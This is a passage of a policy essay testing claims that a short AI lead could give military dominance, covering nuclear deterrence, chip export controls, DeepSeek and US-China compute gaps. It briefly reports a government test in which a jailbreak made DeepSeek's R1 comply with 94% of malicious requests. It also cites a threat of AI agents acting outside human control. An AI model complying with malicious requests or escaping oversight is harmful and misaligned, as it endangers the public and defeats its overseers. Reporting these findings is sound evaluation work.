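| Americans lack thermal sights; Iraqis receive warning but stay behind sand piles | 39 |
| Americans lack thermal sights and control of the air; Iraqis make both mistakes | 40 |
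| Americans advance in a strung-out formation | more than 25 |

The Americans lost over 70% of their force against a defender who made neither mistake, even with all their technology. This seriously weakens the view that better equipment won the 1991 war. But the table also partly supports Aschenbrenner's case, because correcting only one mistake hardly helped the Iraqis while the Americans kept their full technological advantage. Biddle concludes that the more advanced the attacker's weapons are, the fewer mistakes a defender can make and still hold out. If the gap were wide enough, perhaps no real army could avoid enough mistakes to defend itself.

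The simulation covers only one engagement, in a desert, and only two of the many mistakes the Iraqis made. The Dupuy Institute describes an ongoing dispute between military theorists who credit technology and those who credit training, with both sides citing the Gulf War as proof. Biddle's later book, *Military Power*, treats how an army uses its forces as the key to success, according to the Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*.

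An advocate of racing could reply that superintelligence would supply skill as well as weapons. It wouldn't forget to post sentries, for example, and it might be very good at noticing when an enemy had. But a rival could avoid the Iraqis' mistakes with competent officers and perhaps AI a year or two behind the best. China has also had three decades to study the Gulf War. Its military documents include lessons from the war about combining different forces in a single operation, although The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) argues that they gave too little weight to skill.

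The Gulf War analogy moderately supports premise 4, that a leader can convert its lead into military power, provided the weapons are already in the field and the enemy is careless. It does not support premise 5, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition also stopped after freeing Kuwait and left Saddam Hussein in power.

### Finding submarines and trucks

Beyond the Gulf War example, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. He says better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage a rival's nuclear forces from within, and cheap interceptors could stop any remaining missiles. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, answered this kind of argument in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and later went through it weapon by weapon in a podcast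 interview with 80,000 Hours. They conclude that AI will probably not break nuclear deterrence, though they are much less sure of this if AI improves very suddenly.

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. The search covers tens of millions of square miles of sea, radar hardly works under water, and the submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help by combining faint signals from many kinds of sensor. Before the current enthusiasm for superintelligence, *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) warned that new sensors and data analysis might expose both submarines and mobile missiles. But a country would need an enormous number of sensors to watch the whole ocean, some in waters its rival controls. The rival could jam them, sabotage them or send out decoys that sound like submarines.

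Aschenbrenner has some historical support on this point. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to notice and adapt. But Winter-Levy points out that even then the Americans were never close to being able to destroy all the submarines at once. He cites an analysis by the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least another 20 years.

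AI looks more threatening to mobile missiles, which China and Russia carry on large trucks. The United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, and picking out a truck from a mass of images is the kind of work AI does well. Even partial success would matter, because it would shrink the area an attacker had to hit.

The defender's best countermeasures are cheap. It can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, and move the real ones faster or under cloud. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's, which weakens the analogy with 1991, when Iraq could not have matched the coalition's technology however much it spent. A country that is behind in AI only has to make the leader unsure of what it is seeing. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further and argues that AI may help the side that hides more than the side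 that searches, by making military deception more effective. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* quotes his phrase for this, a "fog of war machine".

### Stopping what survives

A country that led in AI and had a good missile defence wouldn't need to destroy every enemy weapon on the ground. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies intercepted, by his figure, "99%" of 300 missiles. That was an impressive defence against conventional explosives, but if the missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the remaining 1% would have meant three nuclear explosions in a country smaller than New Jersey.

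Defending the United States is also much harder than defending Israel. The defender has less than 30 minutes to detect hundreds of missiles, work out where they are going and hit them while they travel at about 20 times the speed of sound. It must also tell the warheads from decoys, which cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but certainly not Russia's. AI would help predict trajectories and recognise decoys, but a rival that knows it is being watched can alter its missile tests to feed the defence misleading data. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a weapon like Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing.

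The remaining possibility is to stop anyone from giving the order to fire the weapons. Winter-Levy considers breaking into the rival's command networks the most plausible way AI might help with this, and also the hardest to assess. But nuclear powers guard these networks more closely than almost any others and keep backups that use separate software or none. They have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system meant to retaliate automatically. An attack on the network might delay retaliation, but the delay would help only if the attacker could also find the submarines and trucks.

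The political scientist James Fearon reaches the same conclusion in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He thinks AGI won't give a country a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence. He argues that even a country with a huge economic and conventional military advantage couldn't safely invade a rival that still had its nuclear weapons.

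### The price of one mistake

Even a disarming strike that is 99% successful can be a catastrophe, because a single surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

If an attacker must destroy *n* targets and has an independent chance *p* of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is *p*ⁿ. With a hundred targets and a 99% chance against each, that is about 37%. The attacker needs 99.9% against each target to raise it to 90%. Real failures wouldn't be independent, since a decoy might work against the attacker's system everywhere or nowhere. That could make the attacker's odds better than *p*ⁿ, but the attacker couldn't know this beforehand, because nobody can rehearse a surprise attack on another country's entire arsenal.

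Lalwani asks what a president would do if advisers said an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would have to trust that the system was right and had seen through every decoy, and then order an attack that, in most public studies, involves firing hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay that takes the possibility of a large technological lead seriously, similarly concludes that a disarming strike might well be possible, but that confidence in its success would be too low to justify launching one.

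Most academic theorists of deterrence think that a handful of surviving weapons is enough to make the attack senseless. But American policy has long tended to treat the difference between losing two cities and losing twenty as very important. On that view, an AI that could find nine-tenths of China's weapons would be valuable even if nobody ever used it, because it would make American threats more believable. This is probably the most realistic version of premise 5, but it would give the United States a stronger bargaining position in a crisis, far short of the complete dominance that Aschenbrenner promises.

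### If the leader can build more cheaply

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, gives the best recent defence of Aschenbrenner's position in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). He accepts that a disarming strike has never been feasible, but thinks the obstacle was money. He argues that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The country leading in AI could then afford several huge projects at once, such as tracking submarines with satellites and underwater drones, and putting tens of thousands of interceptors in space.

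His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel out a dollar spent by the other. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender goes broke. If AI lets the leading country build interceptors for $100,000 while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the leader gains the advantage, because it can stop each missile for a tenth of what the rival spent to build it.

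This answers the point about countermeasures better than anything in Aschenbrenner's chapter, because it explains why a rival might run out of clever responses. But Pimpale's figures don't quite support his claim. A fall from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold cut, and the tenfold cut he forecasts would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. The company accounts he uses don't show how even a tenfold cut would happen. At two American rocket makers, research takes 28 to 48% of spending and overheads about a fifth. If AI made both free, 31 to 51% of the cost would remain, so the total would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale expects further savings on the components these companies buy, some of which cost far more to design and certify than to make. He may be right, but a tenfold cut would require savings throughout the supply chain.

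The rival's costs would also have to stay high for years. Pimpale assumes that they will, because the rival lacks the AI. But a rival two years behind would achieve the same tenfold cost reduction two years later, probably before the leader had finished deploying its interceptors in space. The rival would also see the interceptors being launched. Pimpale expects a threatened country to enlarge its arsenal, interfere with the leader's AI programme or ask for a treaty, and he doubts that the leader would sign one. His argument depends on a wide and lasting gap in AI, so it gives little support to the idea that a lead of a few months could be decisive.

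### When one side improves too fast

Aschenbrenner's critics concede the most to him on timing, because the countermeasures all take time. Winter-Levy describes a race between how fast AI becomes a military advantage and how fast threatened states adapt. If the states adapt too slowly, there would be a period in which the leader might be able to disarm its rival. The most dangerous case would be a sudden improvement in software that analyzes intelligence the United States has already collected. Outsiders could not see it happen, and it would not require building a factory.

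This version of the claim that a lead of months could be decisive fits the arithmetic best. The objection about trust still applies, and it is stronger if the system has existed for only a few weeks. Winter-Levy also expects armed forces to take far longer to adopt a breakthrough than engineers take to make one. But he and Lalwani don't claim to know how long, and they think governments should plan for a sudden jump even if it is unlikely.

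A rival's fear of such a window could be dangerous even if the window never opened. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the strategist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what it can do. A country that expects to lose its deterrent may authorize junior officers to launch its weapons, or may move its missile trucks around more hastily. These steps protect the deterrent but make an accident more likely. Horowitz (2026) finds a similar pattern in how states use AI themselves. States that are more confident their weapons would survive an attack seem less likely to automate them in ways that could let a crisis escalate at machine speed.

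A commentary from LawAI turns this into a dilemma for anyone who says the winner of the race will rule the world. If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner won't rule. If AGI threatens deterrence, countries will take great risks to save it, endangering everyone, including the winner. Aschenbrenner partly accepts this. He writes that the incentives to strike first will be tremendous for a while, but answers that the democracies should be far enough ahead to offer their rivals a deal from a position of strength. However, their rivals have the most reason to attack while the democracies are pulling that far ahead.

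### A wonder weapon or a slow shift

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating two kinds of power as one. Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government, separated them in testimony to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) drew on a paper he had written with his colleague Joel Predd.

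One of the five problems is a sudden "wonder weapon" that gives a decisive advantage to whoever has it first. Mitre's example is a cyberattack so complete that the victim can't hit back through cyberspace. A second problem is a systemic shift, in which AGI gradually changes what makes a country powerful, for instance by favouring large numbers of cheap weapons over a few precise ones. The other three are that AGI could help non-experts make dangerous weapons, that AI systems could act as independent agents outside human control, and that the race itself could be unstable, since countries may attack because they misjudge a rival's progress.

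Aschenbrenner describes both a wonder weapon and a systemic shift in his chapter, and he switches between them without saying so. Hacking that shuts down an army in an afternoon would be a wonder weapon. A lead of a few months could be enough with such a weapon, but it would have to work completely, on its first use, against a target that nobody had been able to practise on. Robot factories and billions of drones belong to a systemic shift. Their power doesn't depend on a single perfect attack, and it would probably be overwhelming in a conventional war, but it takes years to build and other countries can see it coming. Mitre also notes that in the history of military innovation, being able to adopt a technology has mattered more than being first to invent it. An OpenAI paper on international security similarly observes that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic change have often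 shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have.

So the chapter combines the speed of the wonder weapon with the reliability of the shift. Someone who believes in the wonder weapon should put the United States getting there first above almost everything else. Someone who believes in the shift should worry at least as much about how quickly the armed forces can buy and absorb new technology, and could accept being some months behind in the laboratory. According to NSI's 2025 summary of a later talk by Mitre, progress on one of the five problems may also make others worse. A crash programme to build the wonder weapon, for example, would add to the instability and might leave less time to keep the systems under control.

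### The forecasts by late 2026

Aschenbrenner attached few dates to his military argument. He suggested, with a question mark, that AGI might arrive in about 2027, and noted that some observers thought China would be ready to invade Taiwan in the same year. Neither date has passed. He also predicted that rapid progress would make the American government take AGI seriously, which has held up well, judging by what the president and the Treasury Secretary were saying by September 2026. His warning that American laboratories would leak their key discoveries within 12 to 24 months is hard to check, because successful spies keep their thefts secret.

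The technical evidence for Aschenbrenner's case is mixed. He expected early automation of software engineering, and in June 2026 Pimpale described AI help with software as relatively mature, but called AI's abilities in electrical and mechanical engineering and the other fields that weapons require "much more nascent". Anthropic's Mythos model has found unknown weaknesses in software, which fits Aschenbrenner's emphasis on hacking. Even so, Pimpale thinks it unlikely that anyone could simply hack a country's system for launching nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, and expects AI at most to confuse the system, delay it or make its operators doubt it.

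Events have not yet tested the rest of the chapter, because it depends on superintelligence. Even Pimpale, who agrees that an AI lead could defeat nuclear deterrence, doesn't expect the necessary hardware to become affordable until the mid-2030s. If he is right about the hardware and Aschenbrenner is right about the date of AGI, the first country to build AGI would have to stay well ahead for most of a decade before it could disarm a nuclear rival.

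## Chip export controls and DeepSeek: can a lead be kept?

Chinese AI developers have for some time been only about six months behind the United States, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. A country that needed to stay well ahead for most of a decade would have to do much better than that. Washington's main way of keeping Chinese developers behind is to limit the chips they can use. Premise 3, that a lead will last long enough to matter, depends heavily on whether these limits work.

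### Why chips

To build a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, a company needs researchers, data, algorithms and compute. Governments find it hard to stop ideas and data from crossing borders, but the chips that provide compute are physical objects, and very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. The United States can therefore cut off most of a country's supply if it persuades a few allies to help. Compute also strongly affects how capable a model is. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that calls for tighter controls, attributes most of the past gains in AI to increases in compute.

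Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech in September 2022 that the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in chips but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China any chip that combined high processing power with a fast connection to other chips, and it expected to refuse most applications. The same rules covered the equipment for making advanced chips and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make those chips.

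Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, a version of its best chip with a slower connection. This was legal until October 2023, when the department dropped the connection-speed test and restricted chips based on processing power alone. In December 2024 it also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need for a steady supply of data.

The goal of a lead "as large as possible" doesn't specify how large a lead is enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, reports asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer from any of them. This makes the policy hard to judge. A six-month lead is a failure if the aim is to disarm China, but it may be a success if the aim is to fix weaknesses in American software before China can exploit them.

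### The H200 and the rented data centre

President Trump loosened the controls before he tightened them, agreeing in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a powerful chip but not its best. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January. Nvidia could ship China no more than half as many chips as it sold to American customers for domestic use, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips bound for China, and the government collected a 25% tariff as those chips passed through the country.

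Beijing itself then did much to limit the sales. Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the chip by May 2026, but they pulled back after guidance from their government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Nvidia still sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October, while about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November the company announced that it had stopped shipping them but didn't say why.

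By then the administration had also restricted a larger source of compute. Chinese companies had been renting chips in foreign data centres, which was legal because the chips never reached China. The new rule took effect on 19 November. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. That threshold is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or little more than a third of the number DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024.

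The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion to China. It repeals a Biden-era plan for worldwide licensing that nobody had enforced. Data centres already renting to Chinese companies can apply to continue, and some must have a licence by 17 February 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

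The rule may not survive. The Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had also asked Congress for a law to cover such rentals, as if it lacked the power to act alone. The rule also creates a diplomatic problem. Under a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027, the administration had an understanding with Beijing that it would hold off new technology curbs in return for a steady supply of critical minerals, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. Beijing has threatened countermeasures. A court ruling or a trade deal can therefore shrink a lead that depends on export controls, however good American engineering is.

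### What R1 showed

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the first prominent model of this kind, o1, four months earlier and had kept the details secret. DeepSeek published its method. The company gave its existing V3 model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded it for correct answers. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 scored 79.8% on a 2024 American mathematics competition and o1 scored 79.2%. R1 was also open-weight, meaning anyone could download its trained parameters and run or alter the model.

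The low training cost caused as much alarm as the performance. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run for V3 had cost $5.6 million, on 2,048 H800 chips. On 27 January Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion. Many commentators concluded that the controls had failed, since a company without the best chips had matched one of the best American models for very little money. Some added that the shortage had forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient, and that the controls had therefore made the competition stronger.

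DeepSeek said its cost figure left out earlier experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the purchase of the chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to fit the first version of the rules, so R1 mostly shows how much a leaky embargo lets through and is weaker evidence about a tight one. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money, but the bans on advanced chips.

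Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied within days in an essay called "On DeepSeek and Export Controls". He argued that V3, the model underneath R1, fit a known trend of falling costs. He estimated that better methods were already cutting the cost of reaching any given level of ability about fourfold a year. The American models that people compared with V3 were about a year old, so a Chinese equivalent should have cost a quarter as much. He also judged V3 to be somewhat worse than those models, by an amount that should halve the cost again, so an eighth of the American cost would have been normal. He put the cost of Anthropic's own model of that generation at a few tens of millions of dollars, and an eighth of that is about equal to or less than the cost DeepSeek reported. In his view, the new development was that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected saving.

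Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, and outsiders can't check what his company spent. But his explanation fits the numbers better than the idea of a sudden Chinese breakthrough. It also implies that export controls can delay a rival but not hold it at a fixed level, because if the cost of any given ability falls fourfold a year, a country with a limited stock of chips will still reach today's frontier eventually.

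Amodei answers that the frontier moves too. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that only well-enforced controls could stop China from getting that many chips. On this view, the controls are worth having for the period when the most important systems first appear, and it matters less that China could build the same systems more cheaply a year or two later. This position is consistent, but it makes premise 3 depend on premise 4 again, because the United States would have to accomplish something with its lead before the cost fell.

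### 2.7% or seven months

The size of the American lead over China depends on how it is measured. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2026 put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at about 3% and calls it the lowest on record.

Stanford's figure compares ratings on Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The top ratings are around 1,500, so a gap of 2.7% is about 40 points. Under the rating formula, a model that is *d* points ahead should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of its contests, which is about 56% for 40 points. The percentage gap means very little, because only the difference in points affects this prediction. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the gap would fall to 1.6% even though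 no model had changed. Voters also tend to ask everyday questions, on which the best models are hard to tell apart.

Epoch AI, a research institute, measures how long Chinese models take to match each level American models reach on an index that combines many benchmarks. As of early 2026, the lag since 2023 had averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. Epoch dates each model from its public release, so its figure excludes models that companies have built but not yet released. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, their real lead is longer than Epoch's figure.

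The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department, runs the models itself. In September 2025 it found that the best American model it tested solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. In these tasks a model must work through many steps on its own, an ability that votes on single answers hardly test. CAISI also used a common technique for getting around safeguards, and found that DeepSeek's updated R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI belongs to the department that administers the chip controls, but its results on harder tasks, like Epoch's, place China clearly behind.

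The measures can all be right, because two models can seem almost equally good in conversation while one is much better at long technical jobs, and a small difference in score can take months to close. For premise 3, the lag in months is the most useful measure, because the premise is about how much time the leader has. The lag has stayed well under a year on average, although Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thinks it could grow to as much as nine months under the new controls.

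### How much compute each side has

In its case for tighter controls, Anthropic writes that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It attributes these numbers to "an analysis" of the two companies' plans. They match the estimates that Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, published at the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. Huawei's share falls even if it makes more chips each year, because Nvidia's output grows faster.

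Huawei supplies only part of China's compute, because Chinese companies also use chips from other Chinese designers and Nvidia chips that they have bought legally, smuggled or rented abroad. Anthropic gives a much smaller ratio for the whole country. It says that if the United States strengthens its restrictions, it will have access to about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, but attributes this only to "one study".

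*Recursive Self-Denial*, by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds of Rhodium Group, a consultancy that specialises in China, provides another estimate for checking the ratio. It compares two policies. In one, Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent compute through large American cloud companies. In the other, the government cracks down on rental and smuggling and withdraws the licences for the H200.

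| Policy | US compute as a multiple of China's, 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking struggles | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking does well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

The strict figure for 2027 is close to Anthropic's 11. It also fits an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reported by Hindustan Times. The institute found that rented compute makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth. If the United States could stop both completely, China would have a little over half the compute it has now, and a sixfold gap would become almost elevenfold.

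In Rhodium Group's figures for 2030, the gap depends more on China's own chip industry than on American policy. Under strict enforcement, it is 17-fold if Chinese chipmaking struggles and fivefold if it does well. The United States would do at least as well as that fivefold gap under the transactional policy if Chinese chipmaking struggled. For now, the evidence favours the pessimists about Chinese chips. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has started producing the kind of high-bandwidth memory that its South Korean rivals began shipping in 2022, but Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of its output is usable.

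A compute gap translates very roughly into a lead in time. If the leader has *R* times as much compute as the follower, and the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a follower with a constant supply reaches that ability log *R* / log *g* years after the leader. At Amodei's fourfold rate, a sixfold gap gives a lead of 15 or 16 months, and a twelvefold gap gives 21 or 22. If China's supply also doubles every year, *g* is effectively eight, and the leads shrink to about 10 and 14 months.

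Doubling the compute gap therefore adds only four to six months, a modest gain from a policy that risks a trade war. The extra time could still be worth having, and Anthropic's hope for a lead of 12 to 24 months is within the range of these results. But the formula assumes that each country puts all its compute into one model, while companies in both countries divide it among several projects and millions of users. It also assumes that the follower learns the leader's methods as soon as the leader does. If American companies kept their methods more secret, their lead would be longer than the formula predicts. The actual lag has been shorter, partly because Chinese developers have other ways to catch up.

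### How a follower catches up

Published research is the least expensive of these. A paper that explains a new method lets readers skip the failed experiments that led to it. Knowing that something works is useful even when the details are secret, as it was for Soviet physicists after Hiroshima. DeepSeek followed o1 with its own reasoning model in only four months. Open-weight models save even more work, because a developer can start from a finished model. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on models from Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba.

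A developer can also distil a model whose parameters are secret, since it needs only the model's answers to train on. American companies forbid this, and Anthropic says some Chinese developers get around the ban by creating thousands of fraudulent accounts. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had disrupted efforts by several of them, including Zhipu and Moonshot, and OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked the attempt in part to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that distillation produced the gains in its Kimi K3 model and credits changes in the model's design.

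The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can seldom tell how much of a model's ability came from copying. However much copying took place, distillation has limits. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that it mainly helps with post-training, the later stage in which developers refine how a model performs particular tasks. It can't replace pretraining, the much larger computation that gives a model its basic abilities. Because distillation depends on an existing model, it can bring a follower close to the leader but is unlikely to put it ahead.

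Smuggling supplies China with hardware. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion in servers to China. In November 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lost his job for 11 days after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the United States suspects of diverting Nvidia chips. After he returned, he told a Senate committee on 3 December, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

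Until November, Chinese companies could also use restricted chips legally by renting data centres abroad. According to Anthropic, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, were training their best models in Southeast Asia on chips they couldn't have imported.

Unpublished knowledge can spread through spying and hiring. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI supercomputers while he was setting up a business in China. Hiring is legal and harder to stop. The Chinese company Tencent made Yao Shunyu, who had worked at OpenAI, its chief AI scientist. But an investor in Shanghai told Hindustan Times that China's best engineers might leave the country if they can't get enough chips.

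The controls of November 2026 are the best test so far of closing one of these routes, and early signs suggest that it hurts Chinese developers. Zhipu had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but a source told Reuters that the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. Someone familiar with Moonshot said that the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its foreign compute. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, admitted to analysts that training would slow.

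This evidence is suggestive, but it covers only a few weeks and much of it comes from unnamed people. American companies were cracking down on distillation at the same time, so nobody can yet say which measure caused which delay. China still has some workarounds. Its largest technology companies are believed to hold big stocks of Nvidia chips, middlemen may find data centres to rent in Japan or Kazakhstan, and Beijing could let in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. The consultant Paul Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year", because it should show whether Chinese chips can sustain the long training runs that a frontier model needs. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in Chinese state media, quotes Chinese analysts who accept that the controls will somewhat limit access to advanced computing power but say that demand for cheap AI could speed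 up the move to domestic chips.

### When AI does the research

A lag of a few months has proved hard to lengthen so far, but advocates of racing expect this to change once AI does most of the work of improving AI. Self-improvement wouldn't lengthen the lag if both countries followed the same path, but a gap in compute would put them on different paths. Anthropic argues that a developer with more chips can run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and that AI systems that do research will strengthen this effect because they also need chips to run. A compute advantage would then become what it calls "a durable lead in AI itself".

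If AI systems did all the research and its speed rose with the square root of compute, a follower with a sixth of the leader's compute would need about 29 months to make the progress the leader made in 12, so it would fall another 17 months behind. The square root is only a guess. The follower would lose less time if research speed depended less on compute, and far more time if it depended more. Either way, the lead would now grow in months, as premise 2 requires.

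The example assumes the follower has to discover everything for itself. If it can steal or distil what the leader's AI discovers, it doesn't need as many automated researchers. It may even use the leader's AI as its own researchers, since Anthropic says Chinese companies already use American models to speed up their research. So to widen its lead, the leader would need tight security as well as a surplus of chips, and it might have to stop selling its best models to the public, even though those sales help pay for the chips.

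Rhodium Group considers this the central question in the dispute over controls. It writes that AI can't yet build its own successor without human help but may be getting close, and that nobody knows whether that ability will give the leader a decisive advantage or take effect gradually. In 2025, Amodei wrote only of "at least the possibility" that a temporary lead could become a lasting one. Anthropic's 2026 paper states the conclusion without that reservation, although nobody had seen this happen in the meantime. Secretary of State Marco Rubio doesn't seem to think the lead has become permanent. He told senators in June 2026 that it "is not irreversible, it has to be sustained" (quoted in The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026).

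### One race, several policies

Almost everyone in this dispute says America must stay ahead of China, but they use the claim to argue for very different policies. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China. Huang argues that a ban protects Chinese chipmakers from competition, while sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Anthropic wants tighter controls for the sake of what it calls a lead for democracies. OpenAI wants lighter regulation, more data centres and more freedom to train on copyrighted work. Its advice on the government's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

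The Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It calls for removing regulations, approving data centres faster and discouraging state laws on AI. It also calls for stricter enforcement of the chip controls, a position closer to Anthropic's than to Nvidia's.

Transformer accuses the AI industry of selling Washington the idea of a race with China because it served the industry's interests. It traces this pitch to at least 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let China get ahead. In 2024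 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz used the same warning against a Californian bill that would have required safety tests. Soon after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that now manages a reported $1.5 billion, invested mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres.

Those on the other side of the argument have interests too, and Transformer acknowledges its own. Its main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic and also paid for research centres whose staff helped design the chip controls.

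A company's argument can be sound even if the company stands to benefit from it. A chipmaker that profits from sales may be right about how those sales affect Huawei, and a company that warns of a Chinese lead may believe its own warning. Companies use the same premise to support opposite policies, which shows that their interests influence what they recommend, but not that the premise is false. Those interests are a reason to check the additional claims each company uses to get from the shared premise to the policy that would benefit it.

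Nvidia also claims that China will become dependent on American chips if it can buy them. The H200 is strong evidence against this, because Washington allowed the sales and Beijing restricted them so that its companies would buy Chinese chips. Anthropic points out that the Chinese government's big programmes to build a chip industry began years before the controls, so the controls can't be the reason it wants to be self-sufficient. Huang has a better case that the controls help China build its own chips than that they make it want to. Without Nvidia, Chinese developers must buy from Huawei, and their money helps Huawei improve. If that produces the strong chip industry in Rhodium Group's optimistic case, the controls will have helped the United States for a few years but left it with a tougher competitor.

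Anthropic claims that compute is what holds China back, and the delays at Zhipu and Tencent support this. Tight controls would also weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and the company has no chip sales to lose. At the hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of spending years raising his company's profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Someone could make a milder version of this accusation against Anthropic, but the reported effects of the controls give a reason to accept its claim that doesn't depend on trusting the company.

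The evidence supports the case for deregulation least. David Sacks said that R1 proved Trump right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which he said had "hamstrung" American companies. But the order's main requirement for developers of the largest models was to report their plans and safety tests to the government. The order can hardly explain how DeepSeek caught up with o1 in four months, since DeepSeek could learn from published research, had H800s bought during the roughly seven months when they were legal to buy, and benefited from costs that were falling for everyone.

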